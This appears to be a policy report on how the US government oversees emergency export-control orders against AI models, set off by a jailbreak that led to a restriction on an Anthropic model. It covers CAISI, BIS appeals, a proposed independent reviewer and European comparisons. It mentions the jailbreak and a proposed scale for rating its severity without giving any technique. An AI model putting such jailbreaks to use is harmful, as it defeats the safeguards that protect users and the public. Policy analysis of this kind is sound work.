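Judging whether a jailbreak is dangerous takes people who can run the model. In the civilian US government, this is mainly the job of CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces CAISI to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created under a 2023 executive order. Developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

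CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June shutdown. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. No law requires officials or developers to act on CAISI's findings.

CAISI also answers to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. If its testers had concluded in June that the jailbreak was trivial, they would have contradicted a letter he had signed. This does not mean that they changed their results to suit him. But when an evaluator in that position says nothing in public, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff agreed with the decision or had orders to keep quiet.

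The administration has used its control over CAISI several times. In April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

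Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to the ban on publishing in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. He also noted that the June 2 order set up a separate, classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share its assessments with developers and researchers.

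By the fall the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was drawing it closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan for three of the center's senior officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, well before the Anthropic order.

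ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports an argument that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. An evaluator whom the president's staff listen to might also stop a mistaken order before it goes out. But that evaluator cannot then serve as an independent check on the order.

Independence would not solve CAISI's shortage of money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News. Transformer, which also counts a government loan, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute, like CAISI, is part of a government department, so its better record is probably due more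 to its larger budget and staff than to independence.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. This would make the office harder to abolish, but a secretary could still block an awkward report unless Congress also gave the staff a right to publish.

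The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) addresses a different problem. Safety claims about AI depend on tests run by developers or by testers they choose. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. A similar body could assign testers when the government restricts a model, so that neither Commerce nor the developer picks them.

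Outside experts can give a first opinion quickly. On June 13, the day after the letter to Anthropic, Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that the head of a cybersecurity company had seen the research behind the order and said it was not geared toward attacks. One executive's opinion settles little, but someone outside government had read the evidence five days before four members of Congress, relying on public accounts, wrote to Lutnick.

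### Reviewing a single order

Other departments can already challenge BIS's decisions on ordinary license applications. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, BIS has nine days for an initial review and may then refer the application to Defense, Energy or State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation.

If the departments reviewing a license application disagree, it goes to the Operating Committee, where a chair from Commerce hears them and decides. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where more senior officials vote. It can then appeal to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The 90-day limit on license decisions covers every step before the appeal to the president.

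Only government departments can use this appeals process. It works best when the Commerce Department has overlooked a military or diplomatic risk, and it offers little to a company that thinks the whole government is being too strict.

A department can also win license conditions in the committee and have BIS remove them later. Defense officials told GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Defense discovered the changes only when its staff looked up the old licenses as precedents.

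The deadlines are not reliable either. CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026, and 56 percent of those who answered the question reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Industry associations distributed the survey, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the result may exaggerate the usual wait. CSIS suggests that an oversight body could track whether deadlines are met through a live dashboard or a quarterly report, without seeing any application's confidential contents.

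These steps begin with a license application, so an "is informed" letter bypasses them. On June 12 there was no application for the other departments to contest. If the hospital in Toronto had applied the following Monday, its application could still have been with the reviewing departments when the control ended on June 30, even if everyone had met the official deadlines. Those departments would also have been deciding whether the hospital should get a license, not whether a worldwide ban made sense.

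Congress could let Defense, Energy or State appeal an "is informed" letter within a few days. With that right, State might have objected in June on behalf of allies. But the people hearing the appeal would all work for the president, so they would be unlikely to overturn an order the White House wanted.

### Advising on the whole regime

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how an American body can assess a secret security program as a whole. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board has a legal right to see classified files on the counterterrorism programs it reviews.

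In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and three of the five members concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis. The board had no power to end the program, but Congress ended it in 2015. Later in 2014 the board found that another NSA program, aimed at foreigners abroad, was valuable, which shows that it did not oppose surveillance in general.

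The U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot adopt a report without a quorum of three. It had no members from 2008 to 2012. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican. Two of the three sued. A trial judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in July. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not say whether the president may dismiss them sooner.

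Britain gives similar work to one person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, usually a senior lawyer in private practice, for a fixed term. The reviewer has a high security clearance and reports on how the terrorism laws are working. The Home Secretary must put the annual reports before Parliament. The reviewer cannot force officials to hand over documents and depends on a long tradition of cooperation.

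In 2016, while Parliament was debating a surveillance bill, ministers asked the reviewer, David Anderson, whether the intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data in bulk. He chose a small team with security clearances, including a technical expert and a lawyer experienced in challenging secret evidence. They examined about 60 cases to see whether the agencies could have got the same results by other means. After about three months, he reported that the agencies had proved their case for three of the powers, but not yet for the fourth, which involved hacking many devices at once.

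A reviewer of model controls could use Anderson's method to ask whether controls on hosted access add anything to a provider's own safeguards, or whether exempting allies would create much risk. A single reviewer also needs no quorum. But the British arrangement depends on ministers appointing someone willing to criticize them, and on officials voluntarily opening their files to that person. After the dispute over the AI framework, Congress would be unwise to rely on voluntary access. Sweden, by contrast, consults a council of politicians before it decides difficult export cases.

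### How much power a reviewer can have

Letting a reviewer cancel bad orders would be the simplest way to give it influence, but US constitutional law makes it hard to combine that power with independence from the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the head of GAO decide on binding budget cuts, because Congress can remove the head of GAO and an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

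If Congress puts the reviewer in the executive branch instead, the president may be able to fire that person. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause, but it has since narrowed that precedent. In 2020 it held that the president could dismiss the single director of a consumer protection agency at will. In May 2025 it let Trump's dismissals of members of two labor boards stand while their lawsuits continued. That September it also let his dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member stand for the time being, and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

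Congress has a better chance of protecting reviewers from dismissal if they only investigate and advise, because they then exercise little executive power. Even that protection may not keep them in office. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before dismissing an inspector general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later held that this broke the law but did not reinstate them.

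The safest choice is therefore an advisory reviewer in the legislative branch, either in GAO or in a small office modeled on it. The head of GAO serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. Congressional leaders recommend candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate confirms the nominee. A deputy should take over automatically when the post falls vacant.

Advice is easy to ignore, as Commerce's response to GAO's staffing audit shows. Congress could solve this problem by giving every emergency order an expiry date and allowing the secretary to extend an order only by signing a decision that answers the reviewer's finding. The reviewer would have no power to end an order, but the order would expire under the statute if the secretary was not willing to defend it in writing.

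#### Clearances, money and conflicts of interest

The reviewer should have a standing panel of technical experts who obtain security clearances before any emergency, like the cleared lawyers in a court case. Officials could still withhold a particular file, but they would have less reason to if they had to give the reviewer the evidence before extending an order.

The office would not need to match the British institute's budget, because it would test only disputed claims. It would need funding for several years at a time, so that nobody could cut its budget in response to an unwelcome finding. It would also need its own computing power. Anthropic offered the government computing power for testing in its June commitments, but a reviewer should not depend on a gift from a company whose product it is reviewing.

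Most people qualified to serve on a review panel have ties to the AI industry. For example, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Barring everyone with such a background would leave few qualified reviewers. Congress could instead forbid panel members to own shares in AI developers and recuse them from cases that involve a recent employer or its direct competitors. The panel would need enough members to hear cases without those who are recused.

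### A procedure for emergency orders

An emergency procedure must let officials stop a dangerous model immediately, then require them to justify the order while the evidence is fresh. The deadlines below apply to orders that restrict hosted access.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce issues the order, which takes effect immediately |
| 2 | Commerce gives its legal basis and technical assessment to the reviewer, the developer and the congressional committees |
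| 4 | The reviewer receives the underlying test results from Commerce and access to the model from the developer |
| 10 | The reviewer sends a finding to Commerce, the developer and the committees, and publishes a short version |
| 14 | The secretary confirms the order, narrows it or lets it lapse |

The reviewer would answer a few factual questions: whether the reported technique worked, what someone could do with it that they could not already do with other models, and whether a narrower order would have dealt with the danger. The reviewer could then find that the evidence supports the order, supports only a narrower one, does not support it, or is inconclusive.

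The reviewer would also need a consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic says it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies that would face restrictions are writing the scale, so the reviewer should decide how to weigh them.

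Ten days is enough for a focused test but not for a full study of a model. Anthropic's comparison, published on June 30, covered eight other models, three of them from competitors. A reviewer could have run the same technique on those models and looked for more dangerous uses of it.

If the finding is inconclusive, the secretary could extend the order once, for another 14 days. If officials withhold the evidence, the order would lapse on day 14. If the developer refuses access to its model, the order would continue until the developer cooperates, because otherwise a company could wait out the deadline.

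Because a reviewer working this quickly will sometimes be wrong, the secretary should be able to confirm an order despite an unfavorable finding by giving written reasons. Under the *Freedman* safeguards, the government would then have to go to court to keep the block in place, and the judge would have both the finding and Commerce's account.

Under this timetable, the reviewer would have reported on the Anthropic order by June 22, and Lutnick would have had to decide by June 26. He partly lifted the control that day anyway, so Anthropic's customers might have regained Fable 5 only four days earlier than they did. The larger benefit would have been an independent finding on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

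Congress should apply the same deadlines to informal requests, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If officials did not confirm a request by day 14, they would have to tell the developer in writing that it was free to go ahead.

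## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and Sweden oversee export controls

Europe already has several of the checks that the United States lacks. Britain publishes detailed licensing figures and lets campaign groups challenge export decisions in court. The European Union (EU) requires its member states to tell one another about the exports they refuse. Sweden consults politicians from rival parties before it decides sensitive cases. None of the three is known to have ordered a developer to cut off access to a released AI model, so their rules are only a guide to how they would handle such a case.

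### British law and licensing

The *Export Control Act 2002* gives British ministers a broader definition of technology than Congress gave BIS. It includes information that people can use to develop, produce or use any goods or software, or to carry out "an activity of any other kind whatsoever", which is broad enough to cover ordinary model output such as a recipe. But ministers can impose controls only for purposes listed in the Act, such as meeting treaty obligations or preventing harm to national security. Section 8 also bars them from restricting scientific communication or the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary, and no broader than necessary. ECRA has no such protection for publication.

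In the United Kingdom, an exporter applies for a license to the Export Control Joint Unit, which combines staff from the business, foreign and defense ministries. Technical staff check whether the item is on a control list. The foreign and defense ministries then assess the application against eight published criteria, which include human rights, national security and the risk that the goods will end up with someone other than the intended user. The business secretary makes the decision. A company that is refused can appeal to a senior official who had no part in the original decision.

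The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that officials decided 15,010 standard applications in 2025. They refused 501 and found that another 2,865 did not need a license. They finished 91 appeals, of which four succeeded. The median appeal took 36 days, twice as long as the June control on Anthropic lasted.

Britain has its own version of the "is informed" letter. Under its "catch-all" controls, an unlisted item can still need a license if officials fear that someone will use it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Azman argues in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that these controls can apply to an AI model if the exporter knows or suspects that its outputs could support a weapons program. Exporters can also ask for advice about a customer. In 2025 officials answered 1,085 of these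 inquiries with letters expressing concern and recommending that the exporter apply for a license. The government publishes the number of these letters but keeps the letters private.

### What Parliament sees

UK ministers must publish their licensing criteria and report to Parliament every year. They also publish quarterly figures on what they licensed or refused for each country, about four and a half months after the quarter ends. A change of computer system made some of these figures incomplete between 2023 and early 2025. For most licenses, the figures show only what a company may export. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, called the lack of data on actual exports "preposterous" and promised to provide it from the first quarter of 2027.

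He made the promise to a House of Commons committee that had spent years pressing for the data. Four committees used to examine arms exports together, as the Committees on Arms Export Controls. The Business and Trade Committee now does this work, and its sub-committee on economic security, arms and export controls invites members of other committees to join its hearings.

The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of one hearing, shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. Ministers from all three departments appeared together, so none could avoid a question by saying it belonged to another department, as Kessler did in Washington the day before. A defense official admitted that his ministry did not monitor the movements of Israeli aircraft, although some contain British parts. But the committee had received the 66-page annual report only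 the night before, and while its members can embarrass a minister, they cannot cancel a license or a restriction. The old committees had recommended a trial of checks on goods after delivery, but Bryant still preferred to spend the money on assessing buyers beforehand.

Committee members also struggled to learn the government's plans for AI. An internal review had concluded in 2025 that the export control system was "agile and effective" at managing the risks of emerging technologies, but the government did not publish the evidence for that conclusion. When the chair asked whether a new review of licensing would cover the spread of AI, the defense minister Vernon Coaker replied that this was "a discussion to be had", but offered to show the committee the draft terms of reference. That gives members a chance to add the subject before the review begins.

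### Secret evidence in British courts

Unlike decisions under ECRA, British export control decisions are open to ordinary judicial review. A judge can ask whether a minister acted within their statutory powers, followed a fair procedure, and reached the decision rationally. A campaign group can bring the case even if the decision did not harm it directly.

Much of the evidence may be secret. The High Court's *Al Libi v Home Office* (2026) explains how courts handle such evidence through a "closed material procedure". The judge may rely on evidence that the government withholds from the other side for reasons such as national security. A special advocate, who is a security-cleared lawyer, sees that evidence and argues for the excluded party in a closed hearing. The judge then writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the excluded party never reads. Ministers must report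 to Parliament every year on how often courts use the procedure.

The government's senior law officers appoint the special advocates, who are meant to be independent of the government. A dispute tested that independence in January 2026, when, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* (2026), government legal staff entered a special advocate's office and took papers from her safe, including legally privileged documents. She had received some of the material in an earlier case and used it successfully in another. In June, the judge held that the ordinary rules on disclosed documents, which restrict the use of documents from one case in another, also bind special advocates. If those rules applied to AI cases, an advocate who saw a revealing test result in one dispute might be unable to use it in the next.

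#### Arms for Saudi Arabia

The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which was leading a bombing campaign in Yemen. Under the published criteria, ministers had to refuse a license if there was a clear risk that someone might use the arms in a serious violation of the laws of war. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2017, but the Court of Appeal ruled for CAAT in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019) because officials had not tried to decide whether earlier Saudi airstrikes had broken those laws.

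Closed evidence helped CAAT here. CAAT could not see it, but the special advocate could use it on the group's behalf. The evidence indicated that officials had routinely made such assessments in similar settings, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, whose barrister led CAAT's case. The court reasoned that without these assessments, nobody could know how much weight to give Saudi assurances of good behavior. In a dispute over an AI model, an advocate might similarly find that officials who said they had no time to test competing models had run such tests in an earlier case.

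The court sent the decision back to the minister rather than banning the exports, and the government stopped granting new licenses for arms that might be used in Yemen while it reconsidered. In July 2020 ministers announced that they had assessed the past incidents. They treated the possible violations as isolated and resumed licensing. The government had permission to appeal the 2019 ruling to the Supreme Court but did not pursue the appeal.

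CAAT sued again, and the High Court ruled against it in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2023). CAAT's *UK Arms Sales to Saudi Arabia* acknowledges that the court found the group had not proved that the minister acted irrationally. The first case had forced officials to do work they had skipped, but once they had done it, the judges would not replace the minister's conclusion with their own.

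#### Parts for fighter jets

In September 2024 the British government suspended licenses for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war there. It exempted F-35 fighter jet parts that went into a shared international supply, from which Israel can draw. Ministers said suspending these exports would disrupt the whole F-35 program and damage NATO's defenses. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, challenged the exemption.

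The High Court heard the open part of *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) over four days in May 2025, then spent an afternoon in closed session with the special advocates and the government's lawyers. It rejected every ground of the challenge. In rejecting one of Al-Haq's arguments, the court agreed with ministers that Britain had no realistic chance of persuading its partners to stop supplying Israel. It said that it based this partly on the closed evidence, which Al-Haq could not answer.

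The judges also held that they could not decide whether the F-35 exception broke treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law. Al-Haq replied that the government's own criteria required it to respect those treaties. But the minister who issued the criteria had reserved the right to depart from them through "specific measures" announced to Parliament, and the court found that the exception was one.

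In November 2025, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, mainly because of this finding. GLAN, a legal group that backed the case, says in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the case can go no further in the British courts and calls the result an accountability gap, which is fair as far as the courts are concerned. But unlike Lutnick in June, ministers announced what they were doing. They had to tell Parliament openly in order to depart from the criteria, and a Commons committee questioned them about it a year later.

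### The European Union

EU Regulation 2021/821 covers civilian items with military uses, while arms fall under national laws and a separate set of common EU criteria. The regulation's single control list applies in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the list mostly to match what international export-control groups have agreed. The European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can object to an update before it takes effect. National authorities issue the licenses, so a chip-equipment maker in the Netherlands applies to the Dutch government.

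The Commission's September 2025 update to the control list added items such as quantum computers, but general-purpose AI models and their weights still had no entry of their own. The list does include software specially designed to control or deliver programs that break into computers. A model like Fable 5 can help with hacking, but its developer designed it for general use, so that entry would not obviously cover it.

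A member state can control an unlisted item in two ways. It can tell an individual exporter that a license is required because the state fears a military or weapons use, much as Britain can. It can also adopt its own control for reasons of public security or human rights, but it must then notify the Commission and the other members, and the Commission publishes the measure. The Dutch government used the second power in 2023 to restrict exports of some chip-making machines.

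Member states also check one another. An authority that refuses a license must tell the others. If another country receives an application for essentially the same export within the next few years, it must consult the country that refused before approving it. It can still approve the export, but it has to explain why. This stops exporters from seeking out the most lenient government, but does little for an exporter who thinks the first refusal was a mistake.

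The Commission sends the European Parliament and the Council a public annual report on licenses and refusals, with separate information on surveillance technology. The report depends on data from national authorities. In July 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on export controls. Yang (2026) reports in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control* that the Commission wanted national authorities to provide better data sooner.

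Companies challenge license decisions in national courts, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the regulation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy. In *ZZ*, a 2013 immigration case from Britain, the Court of Justice held that the state must tell people at least the essence of the reasons against them, even when it keeps the evidence secret. A European developer could cite that ruling to challenge a letter that gave no details of the danger. But procedures and delays differ among the 27 member states' court systems.

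### Sweden's Export Control Council

In Sweden, an agency called the Inspectorate of Strategic Products normally decides whether to license exports of arms and civilian technology. Since 1996 it has had an Export Control Council of current and former members of parliament from the different parties. The parties nominate members, and the government appoints them.

The inspectorate's director-general chooses which cases to bring to the council, typically ones that involve a new destination or a difficult political judgment. Foreign ministry officials describe the country that would receive the goods, and defense officials explain Sweden's military interests. The members then try to agree on advice. The director-general then decides the case, or passes it to the government if it raises an important question of principle. The council's advice isn't binding, but an official who ignored a united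 council would have to answer to every party in parliament.

The director-general also reports other licensing decisions to the council, and members can look at the files. Because the director-general controls the agenda, members without this information could not know which difficult cases they had missed. A separate council of technical experts helps the inspectorate classify products, so the politicians do not have to settle engineering questions.

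Members must keep what they hear secret, because the discussions can reveal a company's bid, a foreign government's military plans or Sweden's frank opinion of that government. Peace groups, including the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society, have long criticized this secrecy. Voters cannot find out whether the party they supported favored a controversial sale. The secrecy can also quiet the opposition, since a party that privately accepted a sale cannot easily criticize it in public, and a party that objected cannot say so.

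Supporters value the council for much the same reason. If all the main parties have accepted a policy, a new government is less likely to overturn it after the next election, which matters to a company whose contracts last for decades. The government also gives parliament a public annual report on exports of arms and civilian technology. Parliament can use the report to debate the overall policy, but not what each party advised in a particular case.

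### Which checks cover civilian technology

Most commercial AI models are civilian technology, so a check designed for arms might not apply to them.

| Check | Arms | Civilian technology with military uses |
|---|---|---|
| British criteria, statistics and annual report | Yes | Yes |
| British parliamentary hearings | Their original purpose | Yes |
| British judicial review | Yes, as in the CAAT cases | Yes, under the same general law |
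| EU Regulation 2021/821 and its annual report | No | Yes |
| Sweden's Export Control Council | Most of its work | If the inspectorate brings it a case |

An arms sale is also easier in practice for a council or court to examine than a restriction on a hosted model, because it usually has one buyer, a known destination and months of negotiation. A hosted model can have millions of users, and officials may want to restrict it within hours.

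### A sudden order against a model

Suppose the British government wanted to stop all foreigners from using a model hosted in London. The long-standing catch-all controls would let it write privately to the developer about weapons programs or military users in embargoed countries, but they do not fit a worldwide ban. Bryant told the committee in July that the government had introduced another end-use control that year for higher-risk exports, so its powers to act privately may be growing. For a worldwide ban, ministers would probably have to amend the published regulations. They can do this quickly, but they must put the change before Parliament, which can reject it, though it almost never does.

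British export controls would have restricted Anthropic's foreign engineers less. Britain controls transfers of technology inside the country only when someone intends the technology for weapons of mass destruction, so an Indian researcher at a London laboratory could normally have kept working on the model and helped to fix it.

The developer or a customer could have immediately asked a court to suspend the order. Unlike a US court under ECRA, the court could have examined whether officials had considered that other models offered the same help. But the *Al-Haq* ruling came almost ten months after the decision it concerned, so a full judgment within 18 days is unlikely. Judges would also defer to ministers on the danger, as they did in *Al-Haq*, though here their deference would protect a restriction rather than an export.

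In the EU, the June letter would have had to come from national authorities rather than Brussels. If the developer were French, the French authorities would have had to act. The regulation mainly controls exports that leave the EU, so they generally could not have cut off customers in close allies such as Germany or Poland. They would also have had to share information about the restriction with other members, but only "where appropriate", which could have let them keep a sensitive case quiet.

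In Sweden, the director-general could have called the council together that day and consulted it before acting. Opposition politicians would then have heard the evidence before the shutdown instead of asking for it six days later. But the council normally advises on whether to allow an export, and the director-general would not have had to consult it about a sudden restriction. Members who thought the evidence was weak could have told the director-general but not the public.

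### What the United States could copy

The British practice of reporting figures would be the easiest to adopt. A count of "is informed" letters, refusals and appeals would show Congress how often BIS uses its powers, and it would not reveal any company's secrets. Congress could also require the American counterparts of British ministers to appear together at hearings, but it would have to subpoena any who refused. British ministers have a stronger reason to attend because they sit in Parliament and depend on its support.

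Congress could let judges review export decisions as British judges do, but a campaign group like CAAT would usually still lack standing in a federal court.

A council like Sweden's would raise a different constitutional problem in the United States. In 1991, in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise*, the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could veto decisions about Washington's airports. A group of members that only gave advice would be constitutionally safer, particularly if it belonged to Congress rather than the Commerce Department. Intelligence law already lets the president limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders from both parties, who must keep what they learn secret, much as the Swedish members must. Sweden also has a tradition of agreement among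 many parties on foreign policy, whereas in a two-party system one side would have more to gain from leaking or refusing to take part.

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's system of mutual notification, since American states do not license exports. The closest equivalent would be a duty to consult allies, which would help people whom American oversight leaves out. British, French and Swedish users lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision that their parliaments and courts could not review. The University of Surrey (2026) recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts, which an export order can override overnight.

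## What governments must already report

Like Britain and the EU, the United States requires regular reports on its export controls. The Commerce Department must send Congress one report a year on the Export Control Reform Act as a whole and another on licenses for certain blacklisted companies. Officials could meet both requirements without explaining whether the June letter to Anthropic made anyone safer. An older law required them to answer harder questions, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2018. A House bill would bring back some of those questions, but only for chips.

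### The annual report on ECRA

Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires the commerce secretary to report by December 31 on nine subjects for the fiscal year that ended on September 30. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* quotes each subject and gives an answer underneath. The table lists these answers beside what Congress would still need to know about a control on an AI model. The Entity List, in the seventh row, is BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and organizations.

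| Subject Congress listed | BIS's answer for fiscal 2025 | Still unanswered for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on threats to security or foreign policy, and processing times | A "positive impact"; about 30,500 applications, averaging 62 days | Whether the control stopped any harm |
| Effect on US scientific and technological leadership | A "positive impact"; AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Which researchers and customers lost access |
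| Consistency with other countries' controls | Gaps with allies, especially on chipmaking equipment | Whether foreign models have the same ability |
| Help for exporters | 35,516 inquiries answered | When access to a model counts as an export |
| Regulatory changes | A list of rules, guidance and one press release | What private letters required |
| Enforcement, including checks on how buyers use goods | 65 criminal convictions, 53 civil cases, 1,840 checks | Whether providers know who their users are |
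| Licenses approved for "proscribed persons" | 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in nine months | How many ordinary users needed a license |
| Emerging technologies identified under section 4817 | Work continued; no technology named | Whether agencies had identified any model |
| Studies of defense-related industries | Munitions and chemical suppliers | What the control cost AI developers |

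Only the first two subjects are directly about results, and BIS gave each a short paragraph. It wrote that controls had helped by ensuring that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". Later in the report, it described charges that three people conspired to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, a lot of controlled equipment got past the controls.

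BIS also wrote that it had handled licenses "expeditiously". The 62-day average was well below the 90-day limit, but it covers only completed applications. A difficult application that has been pending for a year does not raise the average until someone decides it.

The list of regulatory changes can omit license requirements that BIS imposes by private letter. BIS counted its restriction on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, but the list has no entry for the license requirement, which BIS had told Nvidia about privately in April 2025. The highlights also omit President Trump's offer that August to let Nvidia sell the same chip to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

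BIS listed the May 2025 press release that ended enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, even though Commerce had told GAO that the release was not a final action. BIS could also list "is informed" letters, but the statute does not clearly require it to.

The June letter belongs in the report for fiscal 2026, due on December 31, 2026. The eighth subject is the most relevant, because the secretary must now tell Congress which technologies agencies identified that year. Lutnick relied partly on section 4817, which covers only technologies that agencies have already identified. An entry for advanced AI models would support his reading, depending on its date, while a list without one would support the view that he exceeded his powers. If BIS repeats its 2025 answer, that it "worked throughout" the year to identify technologies, Congress won't learn which ones were identified.

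The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given fuller answers before. In its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS counted 46 technologies it had identified under the same section since 2018. All but one of the resulting controls were multilateral, and the exception expired in January 2023. Unlike the 2025 report, the 2023 report also had sections on actual exports under license and on applications that went to higher officials because departments disagreed.

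The longer report was not much better on results. Its table of contents has no heading for effects on scientific leadership. Officials did write that China's main chipmakers "scaled back development and production plans" after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Congress needs this kind of claim, but BIS gave no source or figures for it and did not consider what the companies would have done without the restrictions.

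### The 2025 law on blacklisted companies

On August 19, 2025, President Trump signed Public Law 119-34, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* reports that Congress passed it amid concern that BIS was approving too many exports of advanced technology to China. In 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even those on the Entity List.

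Commerce must now send that committee and the Senate Banking Committee a yearly record of individual license applications. For each application, the record must give the applicant, the intended user and the user's location, a description of the item and its control-list code, the estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of every related end-use check. This is an improvement for the two committees, because the ECRA report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of checks but not how many buyers failed them.

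Committee leaders could already demand these records, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), so the law does not expand what Congress has a right to see. But the records should now arrive without a request, which helps members who do not know what to ask for.

The public gets much less. The law exempts everything except the totals from disclosure, and it does not require Commerce to publish even those. Officials must also leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation. Even so, a trade lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that exporters might hesitate to apply, because a leak could damage their reputations before they could go to court.

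#### Which licenses it covers

The report includes an application only if the recipient is both located in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and named on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users.

Under a worldwide order on a model, Commerce might therefore have to report almost nothing. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve the hospital in Toronto, Commerce would not have had to report the application, because Canada is not under an arms embargo. Commerce would not have had to report an application for a Chinese engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office either. It would have had to report an application to serve a blacklisted university in Beijing, but Anthropic had little reason to file one. The June letter itself did not have to be reported, because it imposed a license requirement and the law covers only license applications.

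#### The first report

The first report was due in August 2026, but it is not publicly known whether the committees received it. They could have received it without any announcement, since most of it is confidential. Congress made the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Commerce could cite a lack of funding if it does not send a report.

Some records of this kind became public in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 of them. The committee did not say whether the records came from the new annual report. Its announcement attributes the release to Mast's own authority and mentions no vote, although ECRA leaves the decision to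 disclose such records to the full committee.

Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The 2025 law refers to two Commerce lists, not the Pentagon's, so BIS would have to report those approvals only if it had put the two companies on one of its own lists.

### The older duty to justify a control

The Export Administration Act of 1979 divided export controls into two kinds, according to the National Academies. National security controls kept militarily useful technology from other countries, in practice communist ones. Foreign policy controls served broader diplomatic aims, often to show displeasure with a government.

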